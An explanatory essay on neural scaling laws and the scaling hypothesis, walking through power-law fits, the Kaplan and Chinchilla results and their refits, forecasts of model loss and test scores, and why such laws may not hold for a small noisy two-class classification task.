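# Neural scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis: what they predict, and where they fail for small or simple classification tasks

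## What is a neural scaling law, and what is the scaling hypothesis?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes using examples. A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the network's error on new examples to the number of parameters, the number of training examples, or the amount of computation used in training. Over wide ranges, the error falls roughly as a power of each of these quantities. The scaling hypothesis is the broader claim that enlarging simple, general networks trained on broad data is enough to produce ever more capable behaviour. It is an interpretation of the measurements behind the scaling laws, which researchers made mostly on large models of text and images. People have used the term "scaling hypothesis" for several different ideas, including one about tasks far smaller than those language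 models perform.

### Classifiers, datasets and loss

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the classes are A and B. As x rises, members of A become linearly more common and members of B linearly rarer. If the two classes are equally large overall, an input at x belongs to A with probability x, so four in five inputs at x = 0.8 belong to A. Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025) posed this problem in *The Art of Misclassification* and trained small and large networks on it.

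The two straight lines make up the underlying distribution, the probability law that generates inputs and labels. A dataset is a finite sample from that distribution. Franco and colleagues complain that practitioners often confuse the dataset with the distribution, as when a competition rewards the best score on one dataset although the organisers usually want a method that would do well on any dataset drawn from the distribution.

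To train a network, a program repeatedly feeds it examples from a training set, computes a loss that measures how bad its predictions are, and slightly adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. The researcher then evaluates the network on a test set of examples not used in training. The error rate is the share of test examples that the network labels wrongly. Most scaling laws use a finer measure, cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true label. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

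Error rate and cross-entropy can disagree. Suppose that at x = 0.8, where 80% of cases are A and 20% are B, one network gives A a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.99. Both answer "A", which is the best possible answer at that point, and both are wrong 20% of the time. But the first network's cross-entropy is 0.50 nats and the second's is 0.93, because the second gives B a probability of only 1%.

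Those Bs at x = 0.8 are label noise, which here means any randomness in the labels, whether from mistakes or from overlapping classes. A network with enough parameters can fit them by bending its output to match individual training points. This is called overfitting, and it makes the test loss rise while the training loss keeps falling. Regularisation discourages such fits, for instance by penalising large parameter values. A simple alternative is early stopping, in which the experimenter halts training once the loss on held-out examples stops improving. The use of either method can determine how performance changes as a network grows on a noisy task.

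Papers on scaling laws commonly use three symbols. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training examples or, for a language model, tokens (short pieces of text). C is the training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations. For transformers, the networks behind today's language models, C is about 6 × N × D.

### The form of a scaling law

A power law ties two quantities together so that multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted one general form to networks that model images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems:

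L(X) = L∞ + (X₀ / X)^α

Here X is N, D or C, and α is the scaling exponent. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large X becomes, and the second term is the reducible loss. If α = 0.1, making X ten times larger multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.794, a cut of about 21%. The next tenfold increase removes 21% of what is left, and halving the reducible loss requires X to be 1,024 times larger. If α were 0.3, a tenfold increase would roughly halve it, so a modest difference in the exponent greatly changes how much X must grow.

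This progress looks smaller in the total loss, which includes the floor L∞. If L∞ is 2.0 nats and the reducible loss is 1.0, the first tenfold increase lowers the total from 3.0 to 2.79, a drop of only 7%. On a log-log plot, the reducible loss follows a straight line with slope −α, while the total loss flattens as it nears the floor.

Both terms have a meaning in information theory. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and the divergence is the extra loss a model incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. For the confident network at x = 0.8, the loss of 0.93 nats is 0.50 of entropy plus 0.43 of divergence. Averaged over all x, the entropy in the two-class example is exactly half a nat, while a network that always answers fifty-fifty has a loss of 0.69. Henighan and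 colleagues interpret L∞ as an estimate of the entropy and the power-law term as an estimate of the divergence. This assumes that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. In practice L∞ is the constant that makes the curve fit best, and their data gave no meaningful estimate of it for language.

When two resources vary together, the formula gains a term. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used

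L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss of an ideal model of the data. The second term is there because even a perfectly trained network of N parameters falls short of that ideal, and the last because training takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample. If D stays fixed while N grows, the loss heads for E + B/D^β and stops there, so a bigger network alone soon buys little.

Every term in this formula shrinks as its resource grows, so the curve can flatten but never rise, and the formula cannot describe a task on which a larger network does worse. There is also no theory yet that predicts where the formula should hold. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare scaling laws to regularities such as Kepler's laws, which people found by observation before anyone could derive them, and note that no framework robustly predicts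 the exponents in advance. They are optimistic about developing such a theory, but expect it to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases. A one-variable problem with two classes is both small-scale and handcrafted, so it may be one of those cases.

### Gwern's hypothesis and the lazy network

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a network of 175 billion parameters trained to predict the next token of internet text. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, unscramble anagrams or do arithmetic without having been trained specifically for any of these tasks. In response, Gwern Branwen (2020) set out what he called the strong scaling hypothesis in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales and that they can apply fairly uniformly to any kind of data, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated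 behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once. The data therefore matters as much as the size of the network, because it must be broad and hard enough to make sophisticated behaviour the easiest solution.

Gwern argues that predicting text can lead to sophisticated abilities because a network eventually needs them to reduce its loss further. In his illustrative figures, learning letter frequencies takes a network from 8 bits per character to about 5, and learning spelling and then associations between words takes it to 3 or below. The remaining errors are rare and subtle. For example, always picking the right pronoun in a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, rather than guessing "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. The last small reductions in loss therefore have to come from things like causality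 and consistent reference, since little else is left to learn. This argument alone never convinced him, because the necessary text might not exist, or networks might keep absorbing surface facts without getting further. GPT-3 changed his mind because the scaling trend had continued.

His other argument concerns shortcuts. "Neural nets are lazy", he writes, because memorised fragments and superficial cues are the quickest things to learn. If the network, the data or the compute is too small or too unvaried, training ends with the network still relying on them. He therefore says that in deep learning "hard problems are easier to solve than easy problems". In his example of addition, a network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would take up, so memorising takes less capacity when the data contains few sums. Internet text contains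 far too many to store, and eventually the procedure takes less. He cites a similar pattern in video games: agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

A network can solve a single narrow task without learning anything general. Gwern remarks that with thousands of pictures labelled "dog" and thousands labelled "cat", a network can learn two separate detectors and never represent what the animals have in common. A network that models only the orbit of Pluto does not need a general method for solving physical systems, because it has only one to solve. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) notes that in earlier theoretical models of training on many tasks at once, scale helps with the tasks that turn up rarely. The two-class problem on x has only one task, so the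 hypothesis gives no reason to expect a larger network to do better on it.

The essay is less clear about whether a larger network should do worse. Gwern also suggests that a big network acts as a vast collection of small sub-models, whose overfitted members average out and leave a preference for simple solutions. If that held everywhere, a huge network should easily find the straight line in the x problem. But his remarks on laziness suggest that it would memorise if given little or monotonous data. I do not think the essay establishes which effect is stronger on an easy, noisy task, and only experiments can.

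### Two meanings of "weak" and "strong"

Gwern contrasts his strong hypothesis with a weak one, which he attributes to DeepMind in 2020. The two differ on how much remains to be invented. On the weak view, researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as if rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time, and can then scale up each module with more compute.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, a manuscript in the philosophy of science, use the same terms differently. Their weak hypothesis is that test loss falls as a power law in compute. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that evidence could refute only the weak hypothesis. The power law would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew, but no result could refute the claim that some new ability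 will appear at some size.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's case for the power law needs tightening. A power law with a floor always flattens eventually, so flattening counts against it only if the floor and the exponent were fixed beforehand from smaller runs. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give a range of 0.1 to 0.35 for the exponent. But Henighan and colleagues had already reported an exponent of 0.048 for language-model loss against compute, which, read literally, refutes the weak hypothesis four years before the manuscript appeared. Researchers would widen the range rather than draw that conclusion. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed test set has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. These data show no flattening over time, at least at OpenAI, but they don't test a law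 about compute because they plot loss against release date.

The case against the strong hypothesis depends heavily on the word "unexpectedly". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin count an ability as emergent only if it appears sharply and unpredictably, and a hypothesis that requires unpredictability cannot yield forecasts. Gwern's version does not require it. His version would be seriously undermined if loss kept falling over several more orders of magnitude of compute while scores on a wide range of tests did not improve. Its supporters can also predict the model size at which a particular task will be solved, as Gwern did when he guessed that models would solve benchmarks like WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, by 10 trillion parameters.

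The manuscript also draws on a 2023 analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who found that apparent jumps in arithmetic ability vanished when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a measure that gives credit for nearly correct answers. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use this finding against the strong hypothesis, but it also counts against their own argument, because if an ability improves smoothly under a better measure, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend and make a prediction that could be proved wrong.

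Their criticism of what proponents actually do is better supported. Gwern made the same complaint in December 2020, when he noted that almost no researcher would say on record which abilities a model of a given size would have. That has only partly changed. OpenAI's chief scientist expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity (another name for cross-entropy loss) of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), but this forecast doesn't specify which abilities will appear. Even with better forecasts, the two sides can disagree about whether an ability has appeared because, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out, a test that measures reasoning in people may measure something else in a language model.

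### Three claims under one name

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims that need different evidence. The first is that loss falls predictably with scale. Researchers can test this by fitting a curve to the losses from small training runs and checking whether it predicts the loss of a large run. The result applies only to the kind of data and range of sizes tested.

Another is that abilities follow loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, defends a current form of this idea and proposes cross-entropy as a common yardstick for AI developers. His figures, as reported by overfeed.news, fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Henighan and colleagues trained networks to generate images, then trained them further to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with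 size even where the loss on generating images had almost reached its floor, so a tiny change in loss can accompany a real change in ability. In mathematics, they found that success on problems harder than those in training depended mainly on how well a network did on problems like the training ones, and hardly at all on its size. Larger networks did better because they had lower loss. A finished model's abilities also depend on more than loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

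The remaining claim is that bigger models do better on any task. Franco and colleagues use "Scaling Hypothesis" to mean the intuition that a more expressive model will do better as the number of samples grows. They treat neural scaling laws as the same idea applied to networks. On the x problem, their large network did worse than their small one. This result counts against the claim that bigger is better on any task, but neither the fitted laws nor Gwern's hypothesis implies that claim. The laws describe the tasks on which researchers fitted them, and Gwern's hypothesis requires data too varied for shortcuts to work.

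## What did the scaling experiments measure?

Researchers fitted most scaling laws to machine translation, speech recognition, photograph classification and web text prediction. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* notes that earlier theoretical analyses often predicted that the learning curve, the plot of test error against the number of training examples, would follow a power law with an exponent of 1 or 1/2. The experiments also found power laws, but nearly all had smaller exponents.

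### Learning curves in four domains

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), a team at the Chinese search company Baidu, used about 50 years' worth of processor time for the experiments in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They shuffled each training set and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they tried networks of many sizes and kept the one that did best on a fixed held-out set. Each point on their main curves therefore represents the best network they found for that amount of data.

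The table lists the exponents from these experiments. The last column, calculated from each exponent, shows how many times larger the training set must be to halve the error.

| Task and measure | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word, cross-entropy | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character, cross-entropy | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
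| German–English translation, error per token | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition, error per character | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Photographs, top-1 error | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Photographs, cross-entropy | 0.35 | about 7 times |
| Photographs, top-5 error | 0.488 | about 4 times |

The exponent barely changed within a task. Two quite different architectures for predicting words gave the same exponent to within about 1%, and a better architecture or training algorithm lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. But the exponent depends on how the network is scored. The three rows for photographs are for the same classifiers, scored in different ways. Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the true class is not among its five best guesses. Top-5 error fell much faster than top-1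 error.

Hestness and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The classifiers had between 89,000 and 121 million parameters, and the training sets had from 1 to 800 images per class. The power law began above about 25 images per class. With fewer images, the networks did no better than guessing, with an error rate near 99.9% and a cross-entropy of about 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

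Hestness and colleagues sketched a learning curve from such results with three regions: a flat region where error stays near the level of guessing, a region where error falls as a power law, and a second flat region where only irreducible error remains. They observed the last region only on toy problems, not on any real task.

The two-class problem on x starts much closer to that floor. Always answering fifty-fifty gives a loss only 0.19 nats higher than perfect prediction, while the ImageNet classifiers started at 6.9 nats and were still improving when they had used all the data. An appendix to the Baidu paper covers an even simpler problem, estimating the bias of a weighted coin by counting flips. The exponent there is the classical 0.5, so four times as many flips halve the error. Predicting the class at a single fixed value of x is the same problem. On a task this easy, the loss should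 fall quickly and then barely improve.

Larger training sets needed larger networks, though not in proportion. With ten times as many photographs, the best network was only about 3.7 times as large. A network of fixed size eventually stopped improving as data was added, and at that point extra parameters helped. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

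In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) varied network size and dataset size together on six image-classification datasets and three text datasets. They modelled the error as the sum of a term that shrinks with more data, a term that shrinks with more parameters, and a constant. Hoffmann and colleagues later used the same sum for language models. Rosenfeld and colleagues also applied a second function to the sum, which the language-model formulas omit, to make the predicted error level off at the error rate of random guessing when the network or the dataset is very small.

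### The language-model exponents

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The networks ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They fitted a separate law for each resource, in conditions where only that resource was scarce:

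- With ample data and networks trained almost until they stopped improving, L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.
- With large networks, limited data and early stopping, L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.
- With limited compute and the best network size for each budget, the exponent was about 0.050.

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss by adding only parameters takes roughly 9,000 times as many (2^(1/0.076)), so the 1.5-billion-parameter network would have to grow to about 14 trillion parameters. Halving it takes about 1,500 times as much data if only the data grows, or about a million times as much compute.

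These laws predict that loss keeps falling toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the top of their range, but pointed out that the curves must flatten before loss reaches zero. If loss has a minimum above zero, the factor of 9,000 is too low, and halving the total loss may be impossible at any size.

The shape of a network had little effect on its loss. With the number of parameters N held fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 raised the loss by only a few percent. The balance between N and the dataset size D had a larger effect. When Kaplan and colleagues enlarged the network without adding data, the loss improved by less and less. They estimated that an eightfold increase in parameters needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty.

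Their advice on allocating compute had the largest practical effect. According to this advice, a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens, stopping well before the loss levels off. Developers largely followed it. GPT-3, for example, was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

### Why Chinchilla gave a different answer

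Two years later DeepMind reached a different conclusion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of a compute budget in three ways. First, they trained each size of network for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the network size within each. At every budget, the loss fell and then rose as size increased, because networks that were too small lacked capacity and those that were too large used up the budget before they had been trained on enough text. Third, they fit their formula for L(N, D) to all the final losses.

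All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. DeepMind tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation, including a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

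Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and much of the final improvement comes as it drops. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. Partway through such a run, a network's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been planned to end there, so short training looked less effective than it is. The distortion was greatest at small compute budgets. It probably made small networks trained for longer look best at those budgets, and so exaggerated how fast the best network size grows with compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the 2020 allocation was based on the early part of training.

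The range of network sizes also affected the results. Many of the 2020 runs used networks with under 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's used networks with more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line relating the best network size to compute bends slightly, so a fit to small networks gives a different slope from a fit to large ones.

Later work points to how the two studies counted parameters. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, reviews attempts to reconcile the results, and a Chinese news article, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, reports that she presents this as the mainstream explanation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues included them. One of the smallest networks in the 2020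 study, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million counted parameters and 6.4 million in the omitted table. For the 1.5-billion-parameter network, the table adds only about 5%. From the smaller network to the larger, N grows about 3,750-fold by the 2020 count but about 225-fold with the table included. Small networks therefore distort the estimate of how N should grow.

In the same article, Diogo Almeida, who worked at OpenAI at the time, says more bluntly that the original law was wrong because of a bug. But Hoffmann and colleagues had already identified two of the faults the article lists in their 2022 paper, the fixed budget of about 130 billion tokens and the learning rate that fell on that schedule, so his claim adds less to the explanation than the headline suggests.

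People often shorten the Chinchilla result to a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use often trains a smaller network on far more text, because a smaller network is cheaper to run.

### Working the Chinchilla formula

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the formula is

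L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the parameter term is 0.08 nats. D is 1.4 trillion and D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 0.16. The predicted loss is 1.94 nats per token, of which 1.69 is the estimated floor. For Gopher, the parameter term is only 0.05, but the data term is 0.25, so the predicted loss is 1.99. An infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a parameter term of zero and a predicted loss of 1.94, the same as Chinchilla's.

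These constants turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from a published scatter plot by reading the position and colour of each point, and fitted the formula again. They obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Two mistakes explain most of the difference. The program that searched for the best constants stopped too early because DeepMind's code averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The published exponents were also rounded. Because D is so large, rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

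| Constants | Model | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Gopher | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |

(Terms may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

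The original and refitted constants give total losses that differ by at most 0.04 nats, and both put Chinchilla ahead. But the refit lowers Chinchilla's reducible loss from 0.25 nats to 0.16, a drop of about a third. With the new constants, the infinitely large network trained on Gopher's data reaches 1.95 and now beats Chinchilla. For a budget like Chinchilla's, the refit puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants imply about 70, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods and its own choice of 20.

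The practical advice survived the refit, which also removed an inconsistency, but the individual constants are much less certain. DeepMind had reported that the exponent for the best network size was between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this precision would have needed about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate of the constant B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. A loss floor estimated this way is also a poor measure of the entropy of text, since correcting the fitting procedure moved it by 0.13 nats.

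Many scaling papers share this problem. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 used a power law, and that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. The choice of equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusion. Weng's review also has a section on the difficulty of fitting such laws in practice.

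### Image classifiers at larger scale

Language models dominate this literature, but the closest large-scale relative of the x problem is image classification. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained transformers with roughly 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion labelled images. They then adapted each network to ImageNet and measured its error rate there. A plain power law in compute did not fit at either end, so they used

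error = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant d flattens the curve when compute is very small, since no classifier does much worse than guessing. The constant c flattens it when compute is very large. Wrong or ambiguous labels in ImageNet or some limit of the training method could produce this error floor, and the fitted curve doesn't show which.

Their smallest networks gained little from the largest dataset, while the large ones kept improving beyond a billion images. Baidu's speech recognisers showed a similar pattern. In both cases a large network was useful because it had a lot of varied data to learn from. Neither study shows how the same network would perform with a few hundred points on a line.

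### The conditions behind the laws

Several choices that these groups made for good practical reasons also kept overfitting out of their results.

The networks in DeepMind's scaling experiments trained on less than one full pass over the text, so the loss on each new batch was measured on text they had not yet learned from. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore fit their law to the training loss and treat it as an estimate of the test loss. Weng also defines scaling laws in terms of training loss. When a network sees a small dataset many times, overfitting makes the training loss an unreliable estimate of the test loss.

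The 2020 OpenAI study is a partial exception, although people often describe its data as unlimited. Its standard run had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, drawn from a dataset of 23 billion, so it went through the data nearly six times. Kaplan and colleagues noticed no overfitting, except possibly in their largest networks. A few repetitions of a large and varied text are evidently tolerable, but the same can't be said of heavier repetition, and Weng treats limited data separately.

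The researchers also reported results from their best networks. Hestness and colleagues kept only the most accurate network size for each subset, so they discarded any larger network that did worse, and the published curve stayed smooth. Kaplan and colleagues stopped training early when data was scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Curves built this way show what a careful developer can achieve with given resources. They are little help in predicting what happens when someone trains a large network to the end on a small problem. DeepMind's valley-shaped curves do show larger networks doing worse than smaller ones, but only at a fixed compute budget, where the larger networks were trained on less text.

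The scaling experiments mostly measured cross-entropy. The ImageNet results show that the same classifiers can have one exponent for loss and others for error rates, so a law for loss doesn't carry over directly to accuracy. On the x problem, a network can have the lowest possible error rate and still have a poor loss, as with the overconfident network at x = 0.8.

Finally, the data was large and varied. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second collection of web text and on computer code and again found near-equal scaling, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on one corpus. But their formula fitted low-compute runs less well, and they chose a fitting method that treats such runs as outliers because it predicted large models better. Their smallest network had 70 million parameters, so even the networks with under 20 million parameters that other researchers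 have studied are outside the range.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula failed most clearly for networks trained on too little data for their size. Five networks trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. The cause is unknown, and the team left these five out of their main fit. A network with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 training points has 0.1 examples per parameter, which is also below 0.4.

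## How well have scaling laws forecast larger models?

Developers use scaling laws to forecast a large network's loss, or what it will be able to do, before they pay to train it. Forecasts of loss have been good, although companies have published little that outsiders can check. Forecasts of ability have been much worse.

### Predicting the loss of a larger model

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern extended OpenAI's trend for GPT-3 to a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. OpenAI had fitted the formula

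L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second kept up for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. With 1,000 times the compute the formula gives 1.24, a fall of 28%.

Gwern compared this with the step from GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, to GPT-3. He put GPT-2's loss at 3.3, so that GPT-3 seemed to have roughly halved it, and asked what another cut of a third or a half would bring. But his figure for GPT-2 is in bits (the base-2 logarithm of its perplexity of about 10), while GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so GPT-3 lowered it by about 25%. This figure is approximate because OpenAI measured the two losses on different web text. The mistake affects Gwern's argument but does not refute it. GPT-3's new abilities came with a much smaller fall in loss than he thought,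 and the next thousandfold increase in compute would bring a fall at least as large.

The predicted loss of 1.24 nats is hard to check because OpenAI's later published losses are for computer code. It may also be too low. The formula lets loss fall toward zero as compute grows, while DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, fitted to other text, has a floor of 1.7 or 1.8 nats. If GPT-3's text had a similar floor, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.24.

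According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from small models trained with the same methods, none of them using more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is a floor on the loss, to the small models' losses on internal code kept out of the training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, the team extrapolated the curve to the full run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

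The GPT-4 Technical Report is the best published evidence that a scaling law can forecast loss well beyond the range of the fit, in this case by four orders of magnitude of compute. Such a forecast was possible because OpenAI kept the training recipe the same across sizes. But the report gives compute only relative to GPT-4 and omits the sizes of the network and the dataset, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

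### The loss curves of 2026

For more than three years after that, the leading companies published almost nothing about their models' losses. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's figures as part of a proposal for slowing AI development. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve.

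OpenAI's series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

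Anthropic's curve also falls, from the first Claude model of 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on the company's measure of general ability. Each company measures loss with its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights.

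Both curves plot loss against release date, so neither is by itself a test of a law in N, D or C. Between releases, a company may change the network's size, the amount and mixture of text, the architecture and the training method. A falling curve shows that the combined changes lowered the loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) correctly takes OpenAI's figures as evidence against a plateau, but adds that he would like to see the same plot with training compute on the x-axis.

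The flat stretch is just as ambiguous. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same pretrained network or very similar ones. Scaling laws predict how loss changes with compute, so they don't cover a year in which a company puts its effort into something else.

A rough calculation suggests that compute alone did not cause the steep stretch either. If the exponent of about 0.05 that OpenAI found for web text in 2020 also applied to its code, compute would have to grow about 45-fold for loss to fall from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year, and by more if loss has a floor. Better data and better methods probably account for much of the drop. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so even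 10²⁶ is only some 320 times as much, well short of the thousandfold increase Gwern had in mind.

There are also doubts about the measurement. GPT-4o and later models use a different tokeniser from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which changes the loss per token, and it's unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because developers now train models on more code. OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small. A check on other models eases the concern about code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of models with publicly downloadable parameters on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to his results.

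### Why test scores are harder to predict

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss does not determine its score on a test. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and the option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. As the model grows, the probability of the right option rises from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.40, while that of a tempting wrong option stays at 0.35. The loss on the question falls steadily, from 1.61 nats to 1.20 to 0.92, but the score stays at zero for the first two sizes and rises to one only at the third.

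The score on the whole test jumps if the model starts answering many questions correctly at about the same network size, and climbs gradually if those sizes differ. The tempting wrong option might also gain probability as the network grows. If it rose to 0.45 by the end, the loss on the question would be the same, but the model would still get it wrong. Forecasting a score therefore requires knowing how the probability of each wrong option changes, which a single average loss doesn't show.

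Loss can also improve without changing the score. In the two-class problem at x = 0.8, a network that raises its probability for A from 0.6 to the correct 0.8 lowers its loss, but it answers "A" both before and after.

Scores also have a lowest and a highest value. A typical curve starts at the level of guessing, rises, and flattens near the top. Any short section from the middle looks straight, but extending it as a line gives wrong predictions for both smaller and larger models.

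OpenAI avoided some of this difficulty in its GPT-4 report. It forecast results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, by fitting a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. Like a loss, this measure registers small improvements on problems a model rarely solves. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were close for most groups, with the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

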